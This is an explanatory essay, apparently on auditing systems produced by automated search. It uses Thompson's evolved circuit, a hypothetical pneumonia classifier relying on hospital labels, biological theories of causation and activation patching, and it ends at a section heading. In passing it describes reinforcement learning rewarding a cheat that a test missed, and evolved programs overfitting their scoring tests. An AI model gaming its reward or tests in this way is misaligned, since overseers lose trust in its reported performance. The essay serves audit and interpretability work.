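# Explaining why a system designed by optimisation behaves as it does: evidence for audit and assurance

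## Systems made by automated search, and what an auditor wants to know

An optimisation-designed system is one whose working details were found by an automated search rather than worked out by a person. People decide what the system is for, choose a way of scoring it, and start a program that produces candidates, scores each one and builds on those that score well. The language models behind today's chatbots were made this way, as were some computer chips and some of the scheduling rules used in large data centres. Such systems often work very well, but they are harder to vouch for because there may be nobody who can explain why they behave as they do.

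An investigator who wants to know why ordinary software behaves as it does can usually ask the person who wrote it. Nobody wrote the details of a system made by automated search, so the investigator has to work out the answer from evidence. What the system does, which internal steps produce that behaviour and how the system acquired it are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. The evidence that can be obtained depends on how the search works.

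### How a search produces a system

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. It measures each with a fitness function, an automatic score that stands in for what the experimenter wants. Then it copies the better candidates with small random changes, or mixes two of them, and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot. The algorithm scores each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, then breeds from the ones that went farthest because their offspring may go farther still. None of these steps requires anyone to understand how walking works.

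In newer versions, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model makes the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs. The language model rewrites the better ones, and a fixed piece of code runs each new program and gives it a numerical score. According to Beyer (2026), a Google product manager, the company opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, so this way of making software is no longer confined to research groups.

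Neural networks come from a different sort of search. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the numbers in that calculation that training can change. Large language models have billions of them. In supervised training the developer supplies inputs together with the right answers. For a language model the input is a stretch of text and the right answer is the word, or piece of a word, that came next. The score is a loss, meaning a measure of error, so lower is better:

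$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $f_\theta$ for the network, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for an input and its right answer, and $\ell$ for the error on that one example. Random changes to billions of numbers would get nowhere in reasonable time, but calculus offers a shortcut. For every parameter the training program computes how steeply the loss would change if that parameter alone moved a little. These slopes together make up the gradient, $\nabla L$, and the program moves every parameter a small step downhill:

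$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose that raising one parameter by 0.001 would lower the loss by 0.00002. The slope of the loss for that parameter is −0.02, so with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the program raises the parameter by 0.002. It repeats this process many thousands of times, each time with a fresh batch of examples. This method, called gradient descent, changes a single candidate rather than a population, and the slopes guide its changes as selection guides evolution.

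Developers save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints. They also rarely stop after one round of training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations written the way the developer wants. In preference training, people or another model compare two outputs for the same request, and the training program makes outputs like the preferred one more probable. The resulting data show which output was preferred, but usually not why.

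Reinforcement learning does without right answers altogether. The model attempts a task, say repairing a faulty program, and a test or a judge scores the result. One such attempt is a rollout, and its score is the reward signal. In a simple version the update looks like this:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\text{rollout})$$

$R$ is the reward, $b$ is the average reward for comparable attempts, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to this attempt. Training makes attempts that score above the average more probable and those that score below it less probable. The method is coarse because $R$ is one number for the whole attempt. If one of forty steps was pointless, or was a cheat that the test failed to catch, an above-average reward reinforces that step along with all the others.

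### Where the chain of reasons breaks

In a bank's program that refuses withdrawals above a daily limit, an auditor might find the line that compares the amount with the limit and ask what it is for. Good records trace the line to a design decision, then to a written requirement, and perhaps to a law. Safety standards for critical software call for such records. In practice, comments become outdated and programmers leave, but whoever wrote the line had some reason for it, even if it was a poor one.

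A system designed by optimisation has the upper part of this chain. There is a requirement, and there is a score, usually in writing, whose author can defend its form. The search may also have left a log showing that one candidate scored 0.93 and another 0.91. But no one can supply the step from the whole candidate to its parts, because the score applies only to complete candidates. A part stays in because the candidates that contained it did well, so it may be essential, idle or mildly harmful.

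The same is true of gradient descent, even though it computes a separate slope for every parameter at every step. A parameter may have gone up by 0.002 because that lowered the loss, but the slope held only for the values that all the other parameters had at that moment, and by the next step those had changed too. The parameter's final value is its starting value plus the sum of these changes. With complete records, an auditor could in principle trace the whole causal history and still not find a reason of the kind the bank's programmer had, because no one ever thought that this number should do this job.

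A system found by automated search can be hard to explain even when its code is easy to read. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had discovered a rule for allocating work in Google's data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and it counted human-readable code among the rule's advantages. An engineer can read such a rule and work out what it does, but that does not explain why the rule has this form and not another. Even a full record of the search answers that question less fully than one might expect.

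*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of every program, prompt and score from 121 runs of four evolutionary coding systems. A better score could come from a new algorithm, retuned constants in an old one, a recombination of ideas the language model already had, or overfitting to quirks of the scoring test. Tuning numerical settings was the most common type of edit, but changes to a program's architecture or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. Someone who read only the finished program could not tell which lines had contributed to its score.

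### Thompson's circuit

A circuit from the 1990s shows the problem in a system small enough to examine in detail. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that would distinguish between square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He left the design to an evolutionary algorithm and tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in simulation (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

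The chip was a field-programmable gate array, an array of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in memory, so software can rewire it. Thompson gave the algorithm a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits fixed what each cell did and which neighbours it connected to. He allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, which made the task so hard that many people thought it could not be done. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves take 0.1 and 1 millisecond to repeat, some five orders of magnitude longer.

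The population was 50 random strings. For each one the computer configured the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over every burst. If $i_t$ is the total for burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, the fitness was proportional to

$$\left|\; k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \;\right|$$

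The best string passed to the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents that the algorithm picked by rank, with some crossing between pairs and an average of 2.7 mutations each. Thompson ran this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second trials. The best of the original 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, but by about generation 4,100 the best circuit's output looked perfect.

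Thompson could justify every piece of that formula. He made the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ slightly different (1/30730.746 and 1/30527.973) because with equal weights a useless circuit that passed its input straight to its output earned a small score, and the search got stuck there. He used the absolute value because he did not mind which tone produced the high voltage. The best circuits switched partway through the search: at generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for 1 kHz, and by generation 2,800 it was low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. The finished circuit kept the later arrangement, which nobody chose. Neither Thompson nor anyone else could justify any of the 1,800 bits the way he justified $k_1$.

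Thompson tried to find out which cells mattered. He eliminated about half of them by tracing every path by which a cell could possibly reach the output. A program then clamped randomly chosen cells to constant values, keeping each clamp that did no harm and undoing the rest. Some cells had effects too small for this automatic test to catch, so Thompson finished by hand, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Yet some of the cells he could not clamp without damage had no connected path to the output. One of these had two live connections running through it, but the result of its own logic function was not connected to anything, and clamping that function still degraded the circuit severely.

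Thompson guessed that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis of the circuit improved on this guess by showing that the cells sit on or beside the paths of signals whose exact delays matter, and that disturbing the cells has much the same effect as altering those delays. The central part of the mechanism remained unexplained. The circuit shows no detectable activity during an input pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end its output reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a version built from separate small chips reproduced this behaviour.

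The design also depended on its particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the fitness of the best circuit fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second, nominally identical chip, though its performance did not collapse. The cause is ordinary physical variation in the silicon. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. Conventional digital design hides such differences by restricting how parts may interact. Thompson's search had no such restriction, so the circuit could come to rely on any of these differences.

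Hardware designed by automated search has since gone into production. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that engineers had adopted a circuit design AlphaEvolve proposed for the company's next generation of AI chips, although the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called the design counterintuitive.

### What the auditor needs an explanation for

In an audit, someone who did not build a system examines it against stated claims or criteria. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide the work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Assurance is the justified confidence that this work gives to people who cannot examine the system themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, of which they think the top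 two are not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, instead suggests using "assurance" for a product team's checks on its own work, which others would hardly count as assurance.

Audits are also becoming a legal duty. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the safety-framework provisions of its new law (DLA Piper, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires this (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Much of the audit concerns company procedure, and an auditor could probably do a good deal of it without explaining a model's behaviour. Explanations become necessary for four other jobs: predicting what the system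 will do in untested cases, choosing a repair, assigning responsibility, and checking the developer's claims.

In practice, an auditor first needs to predict behaviour, because tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but those trials did not show where it would begin to fail. He heated the chip with a 60-watt bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, and found that the output was no longer steady at 43.0 °C or 23.5 °C. An engineer who knew that the circuit's only time reference was the physical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature, could have predicted the drift. Software has the same problem. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved programs on the private tests of a programming contest and found that two of the four systems had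 overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, two systems improved their public scores, but in the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

Repair depends on knowing where the fault lies. Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator that was supposed to pulse at a set frequency. The winning circuit reached the maximum score, but an oscilloscope showed that it held a high voltage that dipped at irregular intervals, and its pulse rate strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. The score counted how often the voltage rose past a threshold in one second and ignored regularity, so the score needed repair, not a cell in the circuit. Thompson proposed changing the trials for his own circuit by testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only robust designs would score well.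 He was hopeful about this but did not promise that it would work.

Responsibility for a failure is harder to assign than with hand-written code, where one can ask who wrote the line. The person who set the score, the people who supplied the data, the team that did the fine-tuning and the firm that put the system to a new use may all have contributed to a single failure. An audit can help to separate their contributions, but Diakopoulos stresses that it only produces information, and others have to act on it. Even showing that the score caused the failure doesn't settle whether its author should have known better. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes of evolution surprising the researchers who ran it. In some, a sensible-looking score rewarded something its author had never intended, which suggests that choosing a bad score is not always plain negligence.

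A missing explanation is easiest to overlook when checking a developer's claims, because the system may behave just as the developer said it would. For example, a company might announce that its search has discovered a new algorithm and offer a record score as proof. Even if the score is real, retuning the constants in an existing algorithm could also have produced it. Pelleriti and colleagues test for this by taking one program from the middle of a run, keeping its structure fixed, and letting a standard optimiser adjust its numerical constants over 24 evaluations. They then measure how much of the final gain this recovers. If it recovers most of the gain, the claim of a new algorithm is doubtful. The test requires the intermediate programs and the original scoring code, so an outsider who has only the record score cannot run it.

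## Describing behaviour, explaining the mechanism, explaining the origin

Suppose a company trains an image classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It collects 20,000 scans, half from a specialist chest hospital, where 80% of patients have pneumonia, and half from a general hospital, where 10% do. Each hospital prints its name in a corner of the scan. The company scores the classifier by the share of scans it gets right. The lungs show one useful sign, a cloudy patch, and judging by it alone gives the right answer for 85% of patients with pneumonia and 85% of those without it, at both hospitals.

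A classifier that used only the patch would get 17,000 scans right. One that ignored the lungs and called everyone at the chest hospital sick and everyone at the general hospital healthy would also get 17,000 right (8,000 + 9,000). Using the patch at the chest hospital (8,500 right) and outputting "healthy" for everyone at the general hospital (9,000 right) would get 17,500 right, or 87.5%. No other rule based on the patch and the label scores higher. A search for accuracy may well end up with this combined rule, which misses all 1,000 people with pneumonia at the general hospital, whereas the patch alone would miss 150 of them.

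### Three accounts of one classifier

A *behavioural description* states what a system does on which inputs, without explaining why. This classifier always outputs "healthy" for scans from the general hospital. For scans from the chest hospital, it outputs "pneumonia" if there is a patch and "healthy" if there isn't. The description also covers altered inputs. If someone pastes the chest hospital's label onto a general hospital scan that shows a patch, the output changes to "pneumonia".

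A *mechanism explanation* describes the internal steps by which the finished system produces the behaviour. At least two mechanisms would fit. Part of the network may detect the chest hospital's label, and without that signal the output stays at "healthy" whatever the lungs look like. Or part of it may detect the general hospital's label, and that signal cancels the effect of the patch. The two mechanisms give identical outputs on all 20,000 scans, even when the labels are swapped. Their outputs differ on unlabelled scans from a third hospital. The first mechanism classifies every patient as healthy, while the second classifies patients according to the patch.

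An *origin explanation* is an account of what in the data, the score or the search process caused the system to acquire the behaviour. Here the label was correlated with the diagnosis in the training scans, and the score penalised a missed case no more than a false alarm, so ignoring the patch at the general hospital gained 500 correct answers. A further claim, that gradient descent picks up printed letters more easily than cloudy patches, concerns the search process and would need its own evidence.

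None of this is a *justification*, which is the claim that the behaviour is acceptable. A doctor who knows where a patient comes from is right to take it into account, so using the label is not absurd, and the company can truthfully say that it raises accuracy. A patient sent home with pneumonia could reply that the company chose the wrong score. They could agree on the behaviour, the mechanism and the origin and still disagree about whether the behaviour is acceptable. People often offer "It does that because of the training data" as an excuse, but it is only an explanation. A hospital can also have good reason to accept a system that nobody can explain, if a careful trial showed that patients did better with it.

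### The same questions in biology

Biologists also had to separate these questions, because natural selection produces working systems without a designer. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, distinguished functional biology, which asks how something works, from evolutionary biology, which asks why in the sense of "how come?". His example was a warbler in New Hampshire that started south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes of its departure. The bird eats insects and would have starved there in winter. Its species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain cues, and the screech owl nesting next to it lacked that constitution. The shortening days had made the warbler ready to leave, and a cold air mass came through that day.

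Mayr called the short days and the cold air proximate causes, and the winter food shortage and the inherited constitution ultimate causes. A complete understanding needs both kinds, and he thought that many heated arguments about "the" cause of something arose because one side meant proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. For example, earlier writers had explained a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes its legs grow. Both explanations can be true, just as an engineer can find the part of the network that detects the label without refuting a colleague who blames the mix of patients.

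Mayr's distinction is awkward to apply to a trained network's parameters, because training produced them and they also compute the output. The warbler's inherited constitution has a similar double role. Mayr counted it as an ultimate cause, although it is present in every cell on the night the bird leaves. Saying that a network behaves as it does "because of its parameters" therefore explains neither the mechanism nor the origin until someone adds how the parameters act or how they came to have those values.

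Fifty years later, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, asked whether the split was still useful. One difficulty is that a population can create the selection that acts on it. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, gives a simple case: where males outnumber females, selection favours producing daughters, and the cause is the population's own make-up. This happens all the time in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own rollouts, so whatever it currently tends to try limits what training can reward next. A full account of the origin then has to include the mechanism at earlier checkpoints, which makes the two questions harder to answer separately, though they remain distinct. *Ernst Mayr's 'ultimate/proximate' distinction reconsidered and reconstructed* (2003) criticises Mayr's essay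 but keeps a version of his distinction, between dynamical and statistical explanations. That version suits training rather well, since a mechanism explanation follows one calculation step by step, while an origin explanation is often a claim about what training runs of a certain kind tend to produce.

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the biological study of behaviour, drew up a longer list of four problems: causation, survival value, evolution and ontogeny (the development of the individual). Taborsky (2014) credits these questions with guiding behavioural biologists for five decades, though partly through a misunderstanding of the purpose of his article. The list is useful to an auditor because it breaks "origin" into parts. Causation corresponds to the classifier's mechanism. Ontogeny corresponds to the course of training, and an auditor could ask at which checkpoint the output began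 to depend on the label. Evolution corresponds to whatever the classifier took over from earlier models, because a company that starts from an existing network may inherit its ability to detect printed letters. Survival value corresponds to what the behaviour contributes to the score, here 500 right answers. A behaviour that came from an earlier model may contribute nothing to the present score, so knowing its origin may not tell an auditor why it persisted.

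In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because they pump blood. In a later version, which Buller sets out, a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in evolutionary history, the trait was selected because it produced that effect. If the same holds for networks, "the function of this part is to detect the label" is a claim about training, and inspecting the finished network cannot establish it.

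Not everyone accepts that naming a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins suspected that this assumption had crippled the most serious attempts to analyse functional explanation. William Harvey's work supports his view. Harvey announced in 1616 that the heart's function is to circulate the blood, without knowing anything about natural selection. He had worked out what the heart contributes to a working body, which is a matter of mechanism. Since people use "function" in both ways, an audit report that uses the word should specify whether it means what a part does now or the effect that led training to keep it.

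### Which property did the score reward?

Wright's account assumes that one can identify the effect that selection favoured. That is difficult because several properties usually become more common together. Sober explained the problem with a toy, in a 1984 passage that the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes in them, with the largest holes in the top disc and the smallest in the bottom one. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and a good shake sorts them by size, with the smallest at the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest are black, so shaking sends all the black balls to the bottom.

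Changing one property at a time shows that size, not colour, determines where a ball ends up. A small ball painted white would still fall to the bottom, and a large ball painted black would stay near the top. But someone who saw only the balls at the bottom, all small and black, could not tell whether they fell because of their size or their colour.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* a trait. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. The toy selects *for* smallness, and because the small balls are black, there is selection *of* black balls.

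A log of scores from an automated search is direct evidence only of selection *of*. Suppose it shows that the candidates that used the label scored 87.5% and the rest 85%. The candidates that used the label may also have shared something else, such as a general sensitivity to fine detail, which might help with cloudy patches as much as with letters, and the log can't show which of the two raised their scores. A single final score is even weaker evidence, because a classifier that used only the patch would score 85%, and so would one that used only the label. A company that infers from such a score that its classifier has learned to recognise pneumonia makes the same mistake as someone who looks at the bottom of the cylinder and concludes that the toy sorts by colour.

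Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini went further in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. As Sober reads them, they held that if two traits always occur together in a population, there can be no selection for one and not the other. Every heart both pumps and thumps, and natural selection has no mind with which to prefer one to the other. (Fodor later denied that the book makes this claim and said it argues that there can be no *theory* of selection-for.) If the argument worked, it would presumably work for training too. Suppose every scan from the general hospital were also slightly darker than the others. On their reasoning, there would be no fact about whether training had rewarded using the label or using the darkness.

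Sober replies that "selection for" is an ordinary causal claim, and that experimenters separate perfectly correlated causes all the time. One could stop hearts from pumping but let them thump, then muffle the thump but let them pump, and see how the animals fared in each case. Geneticists do much the same when they knock out one of two perfectly correlated genes, then the other, then both. It does not matter that these experimenters have minds, because they are only uncovering the causal properties of a mindless process. This seems right, and an auditor with the model and the training scans can use the same method, rescoring the classifier with the part that detects the label disabled, then with only the part that detects the patch disabled, then with both disabled. The results show what each part contributes to the score in the finished network. They are weaker evidence of what the score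 rewarded halfway through training, when the rest of the network was different.

Another worry about applying the toy to neural networks is that it sorts balls without changing them, while gradient descent keeps changing a single candidate. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, thinks a filter is a poor picture even of natural selection. He imagines ten healthy birds on an island with plenty of food, where one pair turns food into energy twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. That pair's traits spread, although no bird dies early or fails to reproduce. In a computer game he built to replace the toy, each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones, and the game has removed none. There is still selection for being blue and none for size, since all the balls are equally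 large. The distinction therefore does not depend on a filter, and it carries over to gradient descent fairly easily. Training rewarded a property if having it lowered the loss, but not if the property grew only because it came with something else that lowered the loss.

### Woodward's test for a cause

The painted ball and the muffled heart illustrate a general test. If one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces this idea from R. G. Collingwood in 1940 to James Woodward in 2003, and notes that a leading text on experimental design also relies on it.

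The same test works for the behaviour, the mechanism and the origin, but each requires changing something different. Changing the label on a scan shows whether the output depends on the label. Changing the signal that the label is thought to produce inside the network, while leaving the scan alone, tests the mechanism. Testing the origin requires changing the training data and training again, which is called counterfactual retraining. An experiment on one of these cannot replace an experiment on another. For example, however many labels an auditor swaps, the results can show only that the finished classifier depends on the label. To find out whether the unequal mix of patients caused that dependence, the auditor needs to change the training or have evidence about it.

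Removing a suspected cause can change other things too. Covering the label with a black rectangle also adds a shape that was not in the training scans. Leaving the chest hospital's scans out of training removes the contrast between the labels, but it also removes 8,000 of the 9,000 patients with pneumonia. If the behaviour changes after either step, the side effect may be responsible. It would be better to fill the corner with matching background, and to choose the training scans so that both hospitals have the same proportion of patients with pneumonia. The label would then carry no information about the diagnosis, while everything else about the training stayed nearly the same.

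Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, also offers a standard for judging causal generalisations. On this view, a generalisation is explanatory because it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under a relevant range of changes. Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalisation can have exceptions, or hold only within limits, and still explain something. This standard is easier for an auditor to meet than that of a universal law, and it is probably more useful. "The output follows the patch" may hold at the chest hospital for old and young patients and for bright and dark scans, but fail when the label changes. An audit report should therefore state the range of changes over which each explanation has been checked.

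### Does an auditor need to know the origin?

An auditor might accept all these distinctions and still leave the origin to historians. Patients will meet the finished classifier, after all, and not its training. The argument for looking at the origin anyway has three premises:

1. Tests cover only a few of the inputs that a system will meet.
2. On the other inputs, the system's behaviour depends on what it learned, and that may differ from what the score measured.
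3. The training history is evidence of what the system learned.

The conclusion is that an auditor who has to vouch for behaviour outside the tests needs the training history.

Tests don't have to cover every possible input. If an auditor draws 3,000 cases at random from those that the system will meet and finds no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, however many possible inputs there are. Where an auditor can sample in this way, the system's history matters much less. But the result applies only if future cases come from the same source as the sample. Several thousand random scans from the two hospitals would show that accuracy there is very close to 87.5%, but not how accurate the system would be at a third hospital. Thompson's circuit likewise passed its trials and then faltered outside the temperatures in which it had evolved. Even a 0.1% failure rate would mean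 a thousand failures a day for a system that handles a million cases daily.

Varied training data can narrow the gap between what a system learns and what it is scored on, but only for the features that vary. If a system is trained on scans from 200 hospitals, with every sort of label and mix of patients, the label stops being useful for predicting the diagnosis. One small white ball would likewise separate size from colour in Sober's toy. But all 200 hospitals might use a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to stand, and then the marks of a portable scanner would go with the diagnosis everywhere. To know which misleading features still go with the diagnosis, someone has to know what stayed constant across the training data, and that is part of the system's history.

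Mayr gives the best reason to doubt that a system's history is evidence of what it learned. He reports that breeders repeatedly find that parallel lines under the same selection pressure respond at different rates and with different side effects, none of them predictable. He also cites experiments in which two species of flour beetle shared a container of flour until one displaced the other. At 29 °C and 70% humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* displaced *Tribolium confusum* 55 times and was displaced 11 times. Similarly, two training runs with the same data and score but different random starting values could produce classifiers with different mechanisms.

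So the history does not settle what a system learned, but it can still be useful evidence. At 34 °C and the same humidity *castaneum* won all 30 trials, and at 24 °C and 30% humidity *confusum* won all 20. Anyone who knew the conditions could predict the winner and judge how confident to be. In an audit, the history is probably even more useful for suggesting what to test. Few people would think to blank out one corner of a scan, but someone who had seen the figures of 80% and 10% in the data records would try it early.

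The three premises show that a system's history is useful to an auditor, but not that the auditor needs it. To establish need, one would also have to show that nothing else could serve the same purpose, and in principle a full understanding of the mechanism could. An auditor who could read the mechanism completely from the parameters would know what happens at the third hospital without any training records. For predicting behaviour, then, the origin is a substitute for that understanding, and it is more valuable the less of the mechanism people understand. Assigning responsibility and checking a company's claims about how it made the system are different, because both are questions about the history itself.

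### Identical parameters, different histories

Imagine that two companies train classifiers and, by an absurd coincidence, end up with exactly the same parameters. One company used scans that patients had agreed to share. The other used stolen scans, and these happened to include the public test set on which auditors rely. With the same program running them, the two classifiers behave identically on every input, tested or not, and do so by the same internal steps. If $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the parameters and $H$ the history, then

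$$P(\text{output} \mid x, \theta, H) = P(\text{output} \mid x, \theta)$$

Once the parameters are fixed, the history makes no further difference to the output. Two classifiers with the same parameters therefore behave the same way, even if only one has a bad history.

Yet an auditor who does not know that the parameters match should expect the two classifiers to perform differently at a new hospital. A high score on the public test set is good evidence of how well a classifier will do there if it never trained on those scans, but poor evidence if it did, because it can score well by memorising them. Both classifiers will in fact do equally well at the new hospital, so at least one of the auditor's predictions will be wrong. The auditor's reasoning is still sound, since the training history was the best evidence available. Once the auditor learns that the parameters match, the prediction should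 be the same for both.

Some differences remain even then. The company with the stolen scans has wronged the patients, and a hospital might reasonably refuse its classifier while accepting the other company's. A correction to the parameters would work equally well for both classifiers, but the companies' next models will come from different data and may have different faults. On Wright's account, matching parts of the two networks could have different functions if the two training runs kept them because of different effects.

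A company can download a published model, rename it and give a false account of how it was trained. An auditor who recognises the original can compare the two files. Otherwise, neither testing the model nor inspecting its internals will show whether the account is true, because the true and false accounts both fit the same parameters. Only evidence from outside the model can help, such as records made during training.

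### Behaviour that no score favoured

The other hard case is a behaviour that training never rewarded. Suppose the classifier distinguishes the two hospitals by the size of the lettering, because the general hospital's label is in small type. A third hospital, which prints the date in small type in the same corner of its scans, buys the classifier, and the classifier labels all its patients "healthy". No training scan had a date in that corner, so the score could not have rewarded or penalised this response. The response is a side effect of detecting small lettering, which the score did reward.

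Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, made such by-products famous among biologists. Mounting a dome on rounded arches creates spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches. The builders of St Mark's in Venice needed the arches to hold up the dome, and artists then decorated the spandrels. Each of the four holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water from a pitcher, and the design fits so well that a viewer could mistake it for the reason the space exists. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often make this mistake about animals. *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something, but they may have shrunk simply because the head and hind limbs grew. Biologists can test that idea by studying how the proportions of related animals change together.

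An origin explanation cannot always name a reward that produced the behaviour, because some behaviours are by-products. The classifier responds to date stamps because training rewarded something else, the response came with it, and nothing in the training data discouraged it. A by-product can also become useful later. If the company fine-tunes the classifier on scans from a hospital that dates only its routine check-ups, where most patients are healthy, the response to dates will start to raise the score, and training will then help to preserve a response that it did not originally reward.

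An investigator who had not seen the training data could easily get the origin wrong. They might suggest that people with dated scans had mostly come for check-ups, and that the classifier had learned this from its training scans. This explanation is plausible but, in this case, false. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists too often stopped at this point, with a story that was consistent with natural selection but had not been tested against a rival.

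Gould and Lewontin's example was David Barash's study of aggression in mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near each of two nests while the resident male was away. He did this three times at each nest, at ten-day intervals, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy, and also their own mates, much more fiercely the first time. Barash reasoned that a male has more to fear from a rival before there are eggs. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognised the dummy on the later visits, and that showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid would have tested this. When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. These researchers then proposed that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, so that both results still fitted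 the theory.

Choosing between the competing explanations requires a test whose result would depend on which one is correct. If the classifier learned about dates from check-up scans in its training data, removing those scans and retraining should end the response. If the response is a by-product of detecting the hospital label, a search of the training data will find no such scans, and the response should disappear when the company blanks out the labels and retrains.

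## What a model's internals show, and when in training they formed

Retraining can show what caused the classifier's response to date stamps, but not how the finished network gets from a date to the output "healthy". To find that out, an auditor has to examine the intermediate numbers in the network's calculation, which researchers call activations. The computer can print all of them for any scan. Activations change with each input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. They are hard to interpret because a large network has an enormous number of them and none is labelled.

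Studying networks in this way is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), requires such work to examine a network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Intervention matters because correlations are easy to find. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, might reveal which hospital a scan came from even if the network doesn't use that information. Researchers therefore find a candidate part, alter it, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

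### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose an auditor thinks that a particular group of neurons in the pneumonia classifier, $S$, detects the chest hospital's label, and that the classifier outputs a number that is above zero for "pneumonia". With invented figures, the test goes like this:

1. Run a scan from the chest hospital that shows a cloudy patch. The output is +3.
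2. Cover the label with matching background, run this copy and save its activations. The output is −2.
3. Run the original scan again, but overwrite the activations of $S$ with those saved in step 2, and let the rest of the calculation proceed. The output is −1.

The effect of $S$ on the scan $x$ is the difference between the first output and the third:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f_\theta(x)\big) - M\big(f_\theta(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

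$M$ is the output number, and $\tilde{h}_S$ denotes the saved activations. Here the effect is 3 − (−1) = 4. Removing the label altogether had an effect of 5, so $S$ accounts for 80% of the label's influence on this scan. If the classifier relied on the general hospital's label instead, the output in step 2 would have stayed near +3. The auditor would then repeat the test on a scan from the general hospital and expect the output to rise.

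Thompson's clamping of cells was an early version of this test that used constants instead of saved values. Such a test shows whether a part is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, the auditor overwrites everything except $S$. The auditor can also overwrite random groups of the same size as a control, since damaging any large part of a network may change the output. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit (a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour) typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. Networks often have several routes to the same output, and a small circuit rarely includes them all.

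### Sparse autoencoders

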